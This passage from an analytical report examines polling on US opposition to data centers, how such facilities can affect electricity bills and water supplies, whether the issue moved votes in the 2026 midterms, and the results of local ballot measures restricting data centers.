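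| Concern | TrueDot, October | Navigator Research, September |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use and higher bills | 23% | 44% |
| Water use | 13% | 38% |
| Strain on the grid or less reliable power | 15% | 29% |
| Harm from AI | 15% | Not reported |
| Secrecy and too little local say | Not reported | 24% |

Navigator's figures add up to more than 100 percent, so people could name several concerns, while TrueDot's respondents seem to have chosen only one. Concern about water was almost as common as concern about bills in Navigator's survey but only about half as common as bills in TrueDot's, so water is probably many people's second concern.

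OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey and has reason to like a result in which concern about AI itself ranks below concern about electricity bills, because companies can offer to pay for electricity. But pollsters without that sponsor found much the same order. In a January Politico poll of 2,093 adults, the top concerns were higher electricity prices and the risk of blackouts (Plautz and Marshall, 2026, *What do people know about data centers?*). The main exception was people aged 18 to 24, 30 percent of whom chose job losses.

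In University of Houston polling that Lundry cites, 76 percent of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their electric bill. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) reported in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* that a majority of adults nationally in the July AP-NORC poll were extremely or very concerned about how data centers would affect electricity prices or water supplies nearby.

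Concern about AI's overall environmental impact had also grown. In the same poll, 53 percent of adults were highly concerned about it, up from 41 percent in 2025, according to Labow. Among people under 30, the share rose from 38 percent to 60 percent. Only about 3 in 10 adults were as concerned about meat production or air travel, so the growing concern about AI is not just part of a general concern about industry.

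People viewed other kinds of construction more favorably. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, asked about several kinds of development in August. *Boy, Do Voters Hate Data Centers* (2026) reports that data centers were the only kind with more opponents than supporters, 46 percent to 26 percent. New housing had 58 percent support and solar farms had 47 percent.

The Salata Institute tried to measure how much each concern matters to people's decisions. Its November 2025 YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans compared what people expected from a local data center with whether they would support it. People who thought it would lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support it than people who thought it would raise them. That gap shrank by about half once the analysis accounted for expectations about pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life.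 Expected quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor.

This result is weaker evidence against the importance of bills than it appears. "Quality of life" can include being short of money, so controlling for it may hide part of the effect of bills. People who already disliked a data center for any reason might also say that it would make life worse. Still, the result suggests that people who name bills in a poll may also be thinking of noise, traffic and a changed landscape.

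### Can a data center raise other people's electricity bills?

A data center can raise or lower its neighbors' bills, depending on how much new equipment it needs and who pays for it.

A utility has to pay for its power plants and lines however much electricity it sells. It recovers those fixed costs from its customers, at rates that state regulators usually approve. If everyone paid the same rate, the calculation would be:

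fixed cost per kilowatt-hour = yearly cost of plants and lines / kilowatt-hours sold

Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on plants and lines and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours. It has to charge an average of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover that cost. A data center running around the clock at about 230 megawatts would add 2 billion kilowatt-hours to sales. The table shows how this could affect the bill of a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year.

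| Situation | Fixed costs per year | Kilowatt-hours sold | Fixed cost per kilowatt-hour | Change in monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | $1.0 billion | 10 billion | 10.0 cents | None |
| Data center mostly uses spare capacity | $1.1 billion | 12 billion | 9.2 cents | $7 lower |
| Data center needs new plants and lines | $1.4 billion | 12 billion | 11.7 cents | $14 higher |
| Data center closes after the utility has built them | $1.4 billion | 10 billion | 14.0 cents | $33 higher |

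The household gains if the data center adds less than 10 cents of fixed costs for each kilowatt-hour it buys, or $200 million a year in this example, and loses if it adds more. A gain becomes less likely as data centers get bigger. Erik Nordman, who directs Michigan State University's Institute of Public Utilities, told Ramakrishnan and Sanders that a single data center could need infrastructure "on a scale of entire cities".

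Regulators can protect households by setting separate rates, called a special tariff, for very large customers. If the data center in the third row had to pay the whole extra $400 million, everyone else would still pay 10 cents. A long contract with a minimum payment would guard against the situation in the last row. Oregon passed a law requiring sites that use 20 megawatts or more to pay their own share, and the state's largest utility raised data centers' bills by 30 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests*.

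A tariff divides one utility's costs among its customers, but it cannot control the price at which utilities buy power from each other and from independent plants. If demand grows faster than supply, that price rises for every buyer on the regional grid, including utilities with no data centers. A company that pays for its own power lines can therefore still raise its neighbors' electricity prices unless it also adds enough new generating capacity.

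According to Plautz and Marshall, a report by the consulting firm Charles River Associates found that data centers had not yet raised electricity prices nationally, but linked them to higher prices on the PJM grid, which covers parts of the Midwest and Mid-Atlantic. Average US electricity prices rose 6.7 percent in 2025, faster than inflation, but the causes included extreme weather and repairs to old equipment.

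Voters in Pennsylvania and most of Ohio, which are in the PJM grid, had better grounds for blaming data centers than the national figures suggest. Texas has its own grid, so the PJM result is a poor guide to what Texans should expect.

Past prices also may not predict future ones, because most of the construction has yet to happen. EnergyNow (2026) cited a count of 710 operating data centers and 1,062 planned ones. A Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report estimated that data centers could use 11.8 percent of US electricity by 2030, nearly triple their share in 2023.

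Rising electric bills make it easy to blame data centers, even where they aren't the cause, because households can see the increase but not the reason for it. About 80 percent of people who had lived in the same home for three years said their electric bill had gone up, according to Consumer Reports figures that Lundry cites, and 1 in 5 Americans said they had cut back on groceries to pay theirs. A 6.7 percent increase adds $10 to a $150 monthly bill.

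Most opponents were probably reacting to what they expected a data center to cost them, not mainly to higher bills they had already received because of data centers. If existing bills were the main reason, opposition should have been strongest where data centers had raised prices, but there is little sign that it was. *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) found similar levels of opposition across regions in a December 2025 survey of 2,247 registered voters.

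### How serious is the threat to water?

Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell University, told Ramakrishnan and Sanders that data centers' water use is "nationally modest but potentially locally decisive".

Clark and Halsey give the example of a Microsoft data center in Iowa, which used 11.5 million gallons of water in July 2022 while training an AI model. That is about as much as seven typical golf courses use in a month. The data center used roughly as much electricity that month as 100,000 homes.

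A small town with a limited supply might need new wells or a bigger treatment plant to provide seven golf courses' worth of water, an amount that would hardly matter to a big city beside a large river. The cost would be shared in the same way as the cost of power lines. Cooling also tends to need the most water in hot weather, when farms and gardens do too. Companies can switch to cooling systems that evaporate less water, but these often use more electricity, which increases demand on the regional grid.

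Amazon withdrew from a data center project near Tucson, Arizona, because of local concerns about water for cooling, according to Clark and Halsey, and similar objections ended another project in Indiana. Those objections are reasonable in a desert city, but water is a less convincing reason than electricity to oppose data centers everywhere.

### Anger at how officials approved the projects

Some of the anger was at officials rather than the data centers. In TrueDot's survey, 28 percent said politicians not listening had affected their vote, compared with 23 percent who cited the data centers. The two answers may overlap, since residents who feel ignored at a zoning hearing usually went there to oppose a project.

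The city council of Independence, Missouri, voted 5–4 to approve a data center for the company Nebius, with generous tax rebates. Two of the five members who voted yes were up for reelection in 2026, and both lost their primaries. In a recall election on September 1, 68 percent of voters chose to remove a third member who had voted yes, according to *Boy, Do Voters Hate Data Centers*.

Lower electricity rates would not satisfy someone whose main complaint is that the council made a deal in private. Nancy Antunes, a retired Democrat in Massachusetts, told Ramakrishnan and Sanders that decisions were being made "for the company, not for the community". An early public hearing requires little from a company, though it also gives opponents more time to organize.

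### What changed people's minds

Support for data centers was weak even when supporters outnumbered opponents. In Politico's January poll, 37 percent of adults supported a data center near their home and 28 percent opposed one. When the pollster, Public First, asked the supporters whether they would still be in favor if the data center added to households' monthly costs, nearly a third withdrew their support at $5 a month, according to FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home*.

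| Added monthly cost | Supporters still in favor | As a share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 37% |
| $5 | Just over two-thirds | About 25% |
| $10 | About half | About 18% |
| $25 | 39% | 14% |
| $50 | About a third | About 12% |

In the worked example above, a data center that needed new power plants and lines added $14 to the monthly bill. By these figures, a data center that raised bills by that much would lose more than half of its supporters.

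People may react more strongly to a cost in a survey question than to the same amount spread across a year of real bills. The poll also came before most of the change in opinion. By July, only 24 percent supported a data center within 3 miles of home. If the same proportion of them had withdrawn their support at $5, about 16 percent of adults would still have been in favor.

These answers show how easily a cost can turn supporters into opponents, but not how many opponents would change their minds if a company guaranteed that bills would not rise. In the October poll that Chalfant described, companies' promises to pay for power and limit local harm weakened support for moratoriums, but a person can stop supporting a statewide ban and still oppose a project near their home.

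Other polls suggest that many people would accept data centers on some conditions. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favors AI regulation, surveyed registered voters in July for its *National Tracking Poll* (2026). Forty-two percent agreed that data centers had benefits but should disclose their energy use and follow stronger rules, 29 percent wanted communities to limit construction, and 14 percent thought communities should support it. The first answer is an easy compromise because it offers both benefits and protections, but three times as many people chose it as chose simply supporting construction.

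Voters' views also depended on the source of the electricity. In *NEW POLLING* (2026) by Climate Power, which campaigns for clean energy, voters opposed data centers that ran on fossil fuels by 16 points and supported ones that ran on clean energy by 25. The group conducted the survey around the start of February, before opinion had turned, so the 25-point lead is probably out of date. The 41-point difference between the two answers is more likely to have lasted.

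Putting a data center's resource use in context did much less. Clark and Halsey told all their respondents how much water and electricity the Iowa data center had used. A random third also read the comparison with golf courses and swimming pools, and another third read that the electricity could supply 100,000 homes or a new aluminum smelter. More than 60 percent of each group opposed a local data center.

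The industry often argues that people would worry less about water if they knew how much other businesses used. This experiment gives that argument little support, but it is an imperfect test because a comparison with 100,000 homes could alarm people as easily as reassure them, and everyone had already read the large raw numbers. Those numbers may have increased opposition. In Navigator's survey the same month, only 32 percent of Americans opposed a local data center.

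### Is opposition to data centers really opposition to AI?

Many people opposed local data centers without thinking that AI would harm the country. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 61 percent of adults opposed a local data center, while 39 percent expected AI's impact to be negative. So at least 22 percent of adults, more than a third of all opponents, opposed a data center without expecting AI's impact to be negative. Among opponents who used AI heavily, the share was at least half.

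The researcher Andy Masley reviewed polls and concluded that local environmental and economic harms were driving the opposition, according to Tom's Hardware. TrueDot's results are consistent with this, since only 15 percent chose AI harms as their concern. But the question allowed only one answer, so it could not show whether people who chose electricity bills also disliked AI.

CNBC found that nearly 55 percent of MAGA supporters wanted AI development to continue and 40 percent opposed a data center near home. These figures don't show that any of them held both views, because the 40 percent could all have come from the rest of the group.

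Other surveys found a closer connection. The Texas Politics Project concluded, in the words of its title, that *Texans' opposition to data centers aligns with their ambivalence toward AI*. Clark and Halsey found that moderate and heavy AI users were about 20 points more supportive of data centers than other voters, whereas Annenberg found almost no difference in opposition between users and nonusers. The results may differ because Clark and Halsey's question described a data center "used for training AI", which would have reminded people of their views on AI. Timing may also explain the difference, since Annenberg's survey came about seven months later, and by then heavy users may have heard the same complaints about bills and water as everyone else.

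Opinion of AI also got worse, at least in Navigator's surveys. Boudreau reported that the share with an unfavorable view rose from 41 percent in December to 51 percent in September, while opposition to a local data center rose from 32 percent to 58 percent. Even if everyone who turned against AI also turned against data centers, that would account for only 10 points of the 26-point rise in opposition.

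But people who already disliked AI could also have added to the opposition. In December, more people disliked AI than opposed a local data center, so at least 9 percent disliked AI but did not yet oppose one. Some of them probably turned that dislike against local data centers as projects and campaign ads spread.

Plautz and Marshall report an experiment in which Politico's pollster varied the wording of a question about data centers. Among Harris voters, 49 percent favored a plan to build more data centers, but only 28 percent favored a push by Trump to develop AI models by building more data centers. The second wording added both Trump and AI, so the drop can't be attributed to AI alone, and Trump's name could account for most of it.

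Dislike of AI is probably the main reason a minority of opponents object, but it may influence many more by making data centers seem less worthwhile. People put up with roads and power plants partly because they benefit from them. In the AP-NORC poll, only about a quarter of adults thought data centers were very beneficial for technological progress, and about 2 in 10 thought so for jobs. People who expect little benefit have less reason to accept paying even $5 a month.

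## Did the issue change how people voted?

The data center issue probably won Democrats some votes, but they would almost certainly have taken the House without it. In the exit poll, 56 percent of voters called the issue a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. When other pollsters asked voters for their single most important issue, about 3 percent named data centers.

### What voters said mattered to them

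According to Lundry, NBC reported that 23 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial factor and 33 percent called them a major one. Far more voters called several other issues crucial or major: government corruption (90 percent), the cost of living (89 percent), the war in Iran (74 percent) and immigration enforcement (73 percent).

Those five figures add up to 382 percent, so the average voter rated nearly four of the five issues as crucial or major. A voter could call data centers a major factor while caring more about several other issues.

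The AP's report that about 1 in 4 voters called AI data centers "crucial" is almost certainly based on the same result as NBC's 56 percent. Both organizations used the Voter Poll, in which 23 percent of voters chose "crucial" and 33 percent chose "major", and the AP seems to have left out the second group. CBS News wrote that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue.

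The AP and CBS News described the issue as AI data centers, while Lundry, summarizing NBC's result, wrote "AI and data centers". If the question was only about data centers, the 56 percent leaves out voters whose main worry about AI was losing their jobs.

Polls that asked voters to choose among issues produced far lower numbers. In an October NBC News poll, 3 percent of voters said AI data centers were the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason. In TrueDot's late-October survey, 3 percent named data centers as the most important issue in their vote, ranking them 14th of 15 issues. OpenAI paid for that survey and might have welcomed a low figure, but NBC's poll had the same result. After the election, Cygnal asked people what had driven their votes. Brent Buchanan said in the discussion Mills described that AI came last, at 1 percent.

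| Survey (2026) | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Voter Poll, November | Crucial or major factor in the vote for Congress | 56% |
| Voter Poll, November | Crucial factor | 23% |
| TrueDot, October, first half of sample | Candidates' positions influenced the vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
| TrueDot, October, second half of sample | Candidates' positions influenced the vote, after a yes-or-no question | 33% |
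| TrueDot, October | Most important issue in the vote | 3% |
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| Cygnal, November | AI as what drove the vote | 1% |

Prices and the economy came first in most surveys, including Pew's in October (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). An AP-NORC survey put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). In YouGov's tracking on election eve, inflation was about 20 points ahead of the next most common answers.

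Questions that allow only one answer understate how many people care about an issue. If a voter cared most about groceries and also about a data center down the road, the poll would record only groceries. Even if voters had spread their answers evenly over TrueDot's 15 issues, each issue would have received less than 7 percent. More people chose data centers when TrueDot asked what Washington should prioritize in 2027: 10 percent, compared with 38 percent for the economy and 27 percent for grocery costs.

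### How the wording added 24 points

To test its question about data centers, TrueDot randomly split its 1,952 registered voters into two halves and asked each half in a different way. Because the split was random, the two halves should have had nearly the same opinions.

Asked directly how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote, 57 percent of the first half of respondents said "a lot" or "some".

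Respondents in the second half first answered yes or no to whether candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote at all. Only those who said yes were then asked how much. Of all respondents in this half, 33 percent reported an influence.

With about 976 people in each half and a design effect of 1.5, the margin of error for the difference would be about 5 points, so chance can't explain a 24-point gap. The sponsor's interests can't easily explain it either, because both halves took the same survey in the same week. The likely reason is that asking how much something mattered suggests that it did, and "some" is an easy answer. About 4 in 10 of the people who would say data centers had at least some influence on their vote when asked directly would say they had none if first given the chance to say so.

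The exit poll question was closer to the one TrueDot asked the first half of its respondents, and the two results were almost the same, at 56 and 57 percent. If the exit poll had asked a yes-or-no question first, and its figure had fallen by the same proportion as TrueDot's, about 32 percent of voters would have said data centers affected their vote.

This is a rough estimate, because the exit poll question was about the issue and TrueDot's was about candidates' positions on it. A voter angry about a data center might not know where either candidate stood. The yes-or-no question may also miss people for whom the issue was a small consideration. But anyone for whom data centers were a major factor should have said that they had some influence, so the true share of voters is probably closer to a third than to 56 percent.

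The same change in wording would presumably also lower the figures for corruption and the cost of living, so the exit poll's ranking of the issues is more reliable than its percentages.

These questions all ask people to explain their own votes, and none can show whether a vote changed. A lifelong Democrat could truthfully call data centers a crucial factor and still have voted the same way as always.

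### The argument that data centers helped Democrats

*Reason*, a libertarian magazine that supports data centers, called the midterms "the data center election after all". Four survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts came to a similar but more careful conclusion in The Conversation, which Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reprinted. Their combined argument depends on three premises:

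1. Most voters, including many Republicans, opposed data centers near them.
2. Voters associated data centers with Trump and the Republican Party.
3. Some of them cared enough to change which party they voted for, or to vote when they would otherwise have stayed home.

If all three are true, Democrats did better than they would have done without the issue.

The exit poll leaves little doubt that many people oppose local data centers, and so does an August survey by the Massachusetts researchers. Of the 1,000 adults surveyed, 65 percent opposed data centers in their communities, as did 52 percent of Republicans.

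The association with Republicans is also well supported. *Reason* described Trump as perhaps the only national politician still speaking positively about data centers. Lumetta's *Data Center Backlash Becomes September Surprise* quotes a post in which Trump wrote that communities should refuse data centers only "if they want to end up being backwards and poor".

Some Republican candidates had their own ties to the industry. Senator Darlene Graham of South Carolina had received $4.5 million from AI donors, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, ran ads calling her "Data Center Darline" and won in one of the biggest surprises of the night.

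Campaigns and their allies spent $311 million on ads mentioning AI data centers in 137 races, according to figures from the ad-tracking firm AdImpact that NJTODAY.NEWS took from Climate Power. Democrats spent $234 million of that and Republicans $71 million.

The evidence that people changed their votes is much weaker. *Reason* relied on the exit poll majority that called data centers a crucial or major factor, but TrueDot's experiment suggests that majority is inflated. The Massachusetts survey measured opposition, which alone doesn't show how people voted. *Talking Points Memo* said in its headline that the backlash "helped Democrats win", but the researchers wrote only that Republicans' connections with the AI industry "may have contributed" to the party's losses, and their evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

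A May poll by Napolitan News Service came closer to asking about vote choice. It asked people to choose between a candidate who wanted to ban new data centers because of their energy and water use and one who wanted to build them for the jobs and tax revenue. Forty-one percent chose the first and 42 percent the second. The first candidate's share was close to the 40 percent who opposed a data center in their own community, so people may well vote on the issue when nothing else separates the candidates, though real candidates also have a party, a record and positions on other issues.

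Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) made an indirect argument based on campaign ads. It counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with Democratic ads about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such ads from 2020 to 2024. It reasoned that campaigns test messages before spending heavily on them, so more than 130 campaigns must have found that this one worked.

Tech Oversight is an interested party, but the reasoning is sensible up to a point. The tests are good evidence that voters liked the message. However, they usually measure reactions soon after people see an ad, and those reactions may not last until Election Day. According to *Reason*, campaign operatives from both parties told the *New York Post* shortly before the election that attacks on data centers were performing poorly.

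### The Ohio and Texas races

Ohio's Senate race is probably the best single piece of evidence that the issue changed votes. Sherrod Brown attacked Jon Husted's record of recruiting data centers, and according to Lundry, an August memo from the National Republican Senatorial Committee called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". Brown won by about five points, and CBS News found that Ohioans who opposed a data center in their community voted for him.

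CBS News also found that Brown had large leads among younger voters, independents and people who rated the economy badly. Many of those people must also have opposed data centers, so the exit poll can't show which of these influenced their votes. Voters also already knew Brown as a former senator.

In the Ohio governor's race, Vivek Ramaswamy called for a moratorium on data centers and still lost to Amy Acton. Democrats therefore beat both a Republican who had courted the industry and one who had turned against it. Data centers may have added to Brown's margin, but Democrats evidently had other advantages in Ohio that year.

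In Texas, Gina Hinojosa, who promised to halt new data center approvals, beat Greg Abbott. *The data center backlash bursts into the midterms* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) describes a Texas ad that opened with someone typing a question about electricity into a chatbot. Abbott's change of position in August makes the result harder to interpret. Voters who believed him had less reason to base their vote on this issue, but those who thought it was a ploy could still hold his earlier support for the industry against him.

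Democrats won Senate seats in Texas, South Carolina and Iowa that day, and the governorships of Georgia, Iowa and Nevada. Whatever caused those victories probably helped Hinojosa win in Texas too, so that result may not need a special explanation.

Pennsylvania is a counterexample, because the candidate with the stricter position on data centers lost. Republican Stacy Garrity promised a full pause in data center development, according to Pluribus News, while Democrat Josh Shapiro wanted data centers to supply their own energy. However, Shapiro was the incumbent, and it was a very good year for his party.

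Slade, Stockton and colleagues (2026), in *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson*, wrote that candidates who backed national or statewide moratoriums "won at all levels of government". This is true, but Ramaswamy and Garrity also backed a halt and lost. In these statewide contests, a candidate's party predicted the result better than their position on data centers.

*Newsweek* had scored every member of Congress on AI policy, from 1 for skeptics to 5 for "boosters" who wanted to speed up AI adoption. By the time it published its analysis, 15 House Republican incumbents had lost, and 13 of them were boosters.

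That figure should be compared with the figure for Republicans who kept their seats. If 80 percent of all House Republicans were boosters, one would expect 12 boosters among any 15. *Newsweek* itself reported a wide gap between the parties on data centers, with Republicans averaging 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Because Republicans lost the election, most of the defeated incumbents were bound to come from the party friendlier to data centers.

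### Were the opponents already Democrats?

People who opposed local data centers were already more likely to be Democrats. That could explain why they voted Democratic somewhat more often than the electorate as a whole, even if data centers changed no one's vote. The same problem affects the CBS News finding about Ohio.

Democrats may also have come to oppose data centers because their party's candidates did. Many had no opinion on the issue until those candidates began attacking data centers, and people often adopt the views of politicians they already like. Opponents would then be more likely to vote Democratic even though their opposition had not changed their vote.

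Republicans who opposed a local data center voted predominantly for Republican candidates, CBS News reported. They were the voters the issue could most obviously have won over for the Democrats. Only 6 percent of Republicans, or about 2 percent of all voters, voted for a Democrat for the House. Even if all of them had switched because of data centers, the issue would have raised the Democratic share by only about 2 points.

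Independents who voted Democratic could have mattered more. They were about 18 percent of the electorate, and some had presumably voted for Republicans before. A few may have stopped calling themselves Republicans because of a local data center project. The issue could also have brought out voters who would otherwise have stayed home. The exit poll can't measure either effect, because its interviewers asked each person about only one election and spoke only to people who had voted.

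### Did advertising about data centers backfire?

Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who did not, according to an analysis that Dave Vorland posted on X the day after the election. *Reason* accepted the finding without giving figures and called it the only evidence against its view.

*Reason*'s explanation was that Democrats could not easily stand out once Republicans were attacking data centers too. By late September, more than 700 candidates had run digital ads about data centers, according to Greenwood's *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (2026). NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) reported that both parties had spent millions of dollars on ads attacking data centers.

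But if the parties had canceled each other out, Democrats who used the ads should have done about as well as other Democrats, not worse.

A better explanation is that campaigns choose their ads according to the race. Candidates in safe seats may hardly advertise, while those in difficult races spend heavily and try every promising message. Suppose ads about data centers raised a Democrat's vote by 1 point wherever they ran, but Democrats ran them only in districts where they would otherwise have got 48 percent. Democrats in safer districts ran no such ads and got 60 percent. The candidates with the ads would average 49 percent and appear to do 11 points worse, even though the ads had helped them.

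Comparing each candidate's result with the party's earlier results in the same district would be more informative. Even then, a campaign that was falling behind might have turned to data centers because its other messages were failing. The finding is a good reason to doubt that these ads were unusually powerful, but it doesn't show that they lost Democrats votes.

### Are electricity bills part of the cost-of-living vote?

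*Reason* responded to the 3 percent figure by noting that a plurality of voters in the same NBC poll named the cost of living as their top concern. Higher electricity prices were the main complaint about data centers, so some voters who were angry about data centers would have chosen the cost of living instead.

Concerns about data centers and the cost of living overlapped in the exit poll. Fifty-six percent of voters called data centers a crucial or major factor, and 89 percent said the same of the cost of living, so at least 45 percent must have said it of both. That means at least four-fifths of the voters who rated data centers that highly also rated the cost of living that highly. In Climate Power's post-election survey, voters blamed AI data centers for worsening energy prices more than they blamed anything else, including oil and gas companies and Trump.

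Lundry saw the same connection but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He called it "an affordability election" in which data centers were the part voters could see. Voters can't use a ballot to reject grocery prices, as they can a 200-acre campus beside a subdivision.

The disagreement is about how these voters would have voted without the data centers. If someone angry about groceries, rent and gasoline was going to vote Democratic anyway, anger about a data center didn't change their vote. The issue affected votes only if it made people angrier about prices or gave them a new reason to blame Republicans. It may have given them a new reason, since voters could see Trump promoting the buildings they blamed for their bills. But Democrats had many other ways to blame him for high prices.

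The reply also doesn't account for everyone who disliked data centers. Fewer than a quarter of TrueDot's respondents chose electricity bills as their main concern. Stephen Ansolabehere, who worked on the polling described by the Salata Institute, said people were also asking "what it will feel like to live next to one". A poll might not identify someone who objected mainly to noise or a changed landscape as a cost-of-living voter.

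*Reason* also argued that 3 percent was impressive because no one would have named data centers in 2024. The increase does show how quickly the issue emerged, but the voters who named it are still a small group, and many of them were probably Democrats already.

### How many votes could it have moved?

Democrats won about 56 percent of the House vote. Even if all of the 3 percent of voters who put data centers first switched from Republicans to Democrats because of the issue, Democrats would have won about 53 percent without those switches. The actual number of switchers could be higher, because people can change their vote over an issue that isn't their first concern, or lower, because many of the 3 percent would have voted Democratic anyway.

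A small effect could still decide a close race. Brown won by about five points, so the result would have been a tie if 2.5 percent of Ohio's voters had switched from Brown to Husted. If candidates' positions on data centers influenced a third of Ohioans, as in TrueDot's second group, the issue could have decided the race by moving only about 1 in 13 of them to Brown. That is possible in a state with so much advertising on the subject, but there is no direct evidence that it happened.

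Nationally, Democrats were ahead before most of the campaign over data centers. They led by 7 points in an early August poll, according to Cygnal's *What Is a Populist?* (2026), and by 12 in Quinnipiac's September poll, about the same as their final margin. The polls come from different firms, so a late gain is possible, but a large one is unlikely.

Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, conceded that high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm losses for the president's party all predicted a Democratic victory. He added, correctly, that few people had predicted one so large, but an unexpectedly large victory is not evidence for any particular cause. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026), an AP story based on the Voter Poll, reported that most voters appeared exhausted and exasperated by Trump, which could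 explain the size of the victory just as well.

### What would show an effect

A good test would compare places where companies had proposed data centers with similar places where they had not. Since Democrats gained almost everywhere, the useful measure is how much more they gained near the proposed sites:

effect of a proposed site = change in Democratic share near sites − change in similar places without one

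Suppose the Democratic vote share rose from 40 to 49 percent in precincts near proposed sites and from 41 to 48 percent in similar precincts elsewhere. The 7-point rise elsewhere would estimate the effect of everything that influenced both groups, such as prices and Trump. The other 2 points of the 9-point rise near proposed sites would be the estimated effect of a proposed data center nearby.

Similar places are hard to find. Developers look for cheap land, power lines and willing officials, so they tend to choose areas that differ from their neighbors in ways that could also affect voting. Researchers could check whether voting had shifted in similar ways in the two groups of precincts in earlier elections. They could also use as comparisons sites that a company seriously considered before choosing another county for reasons unrelated to politics.

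*Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) points to a surprise Democratic victory in New Jersey's 2nd Congressional District as a sign that the issue mattered. One result isn't enough to tell whether a local issue or the national swing decided the race, and Democrats also defeated a Republican incumbent, Thomas Kean Jr., elsewhere in the state. The case would be stronger if the party had gained more in towns near an existing or proposed data center than in the rest of the 2nd District.

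Even a careful local comparison would miss part of the effect, because campaign ads and worries about electricity bills reached whole states. If data centers shifted votes equally in both groups of precincts, the formula would give zero.

Advertising experiments could measure some of what the comparison misses. A campaign could randomly choose which areas received ads about data centers and which received ads about another issue, such as health care, then compare precinct results. Random assignment would also solve the problem with Vorland's comparison, because difficult races would be about equally common in both groups.

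Researchers could also interview the same people repeatedly. They could compare voters who had the same party and the same view of Trump in 2025, before most people had an opinion on data centers, and see whether those who later turned against data centers moved further toward Democrats than the rest. The order would matter, because someone leaving the Republican Party before turning against data centers would be evidence that the change in party affected their view of data centers, rather than the reverse.

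## Did voters decide the same way on local ballot measures?

On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 47 local measures about data centers, and the side favoring restrictions won 46, according to Lundry. That side received 73 percent of about 260,000 votes, close to the 76 percent of exit poll voters who opposed a data center in their own community.

Ballot measures are a useful check on the poll because the count includes everyone who votes on the question, not just those who agree to talk to a pollster. Most of the measures also had legal force, so voting for a ban, unlike opposing a data center in a survey, could mean giving up tax revenue and construction jobs for the town.

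### Why reports gave different totals

Lundry's total comes from his online tracker, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, counted 40 wins in 41 measures for the side favoring restrictions, as Bonatesta (2026) reported in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*. Reason wrote on the afternoon after the election that this side had won 39 of 41.

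Lundry and Ballotpedia agree that the only exception was Harwood, North Dakota, and that 21 of the measures were in Ohio. Compared by type, Lundry's list has six more measures than Ballotpedia's: four moratoriums in Maine, one advisory question and one ban. Maine's Secretary of State does not report local questions, so Redbud Consulting had to get those counts from each town, and Ballotpedia may have missed some of the measures. The two lists are not independent, because Redbud Consulting started partly from Ballotpedia's.

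*Reason* did not name its second exception and may have relied on an early count of a close contest. The closest contest was in Sprigg Township, Ohio, where a zoning measure passed with 53 percent of 627 ballots, a margin of about 40 votes.

Other articles took their totals from Lundry's tracker while officials were still counting votes. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*, counted 45 measures on November 7. Two days later, The VW Independent's *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot* (2026) reported 44 wins for restriction, one loss and two unfinished counts. The unfinished counts were probably in Alhambra, California, and Boulder City, Nevada, because the tracker treated results in those two states as incomplete until the county declared them final. Lundry evidently added both to the wins for restriction. In Alhambra, 83 percent had voted to lock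 in a ban on data centers.

None of these results was certified when the reports came out. Late ballots could have changed the percentages slightly, but they could have reversed few of the outcomes, because the side favoring restrictions had about 77 percent of the vote in the median contest.

### What voters were deciding

The questions differed between measures, so Lundry classified each answer as either restricting or allowing data centers. Voters rejected all 13 measures in which a "yes" vote allowed data centers, and approved all but Harwood's among the other 34, in which a "yes" vote restricted them. A habit of voting no on unfamiliar questions therefore can't explain the results.

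| Type of measure | Lundry's count | Ballotpedia's count | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory questions | 10 | 9 | 81% |
| Votes on a particular site or project | 6 | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centers of any size | 4 | 5 | 78% |
| Moratoriums | 7 | 3 | 74% |
| Bans above a size or power limit | 14 | 12 | 71% |
| Procedural rules | 5 | 5 | 51% |
| Conditions on tax breaks | 1 | 1 | 87% |

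Lundry's averages give a village the same weight as a city. A place's size seems to have made little difference, because the simple average of all 47 results is also about 73 percent. In Morgan County, Illinois, 88 percent of more than 10,000 voters chose restriction.

Advisory questions, which have no legal force, had the highest average of any type with more than one measure. But the 32 measures that were neither advisory nor procedural still averaged about 75 percent. If many people opposed data centers only when their vote had no consequences, the binding votes should have been much closer.

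The averages also compare different towns, so they can't show exactly how much the type of measure mattered. Bans on data centers of any size did 7 points better than the milder bans that applied only to large ones. If the same people had voted on both, those who wanted some limit should have supported the milder ban at least as much. The four places that voted on complete bans were probably more hostile to data centers to begin with.

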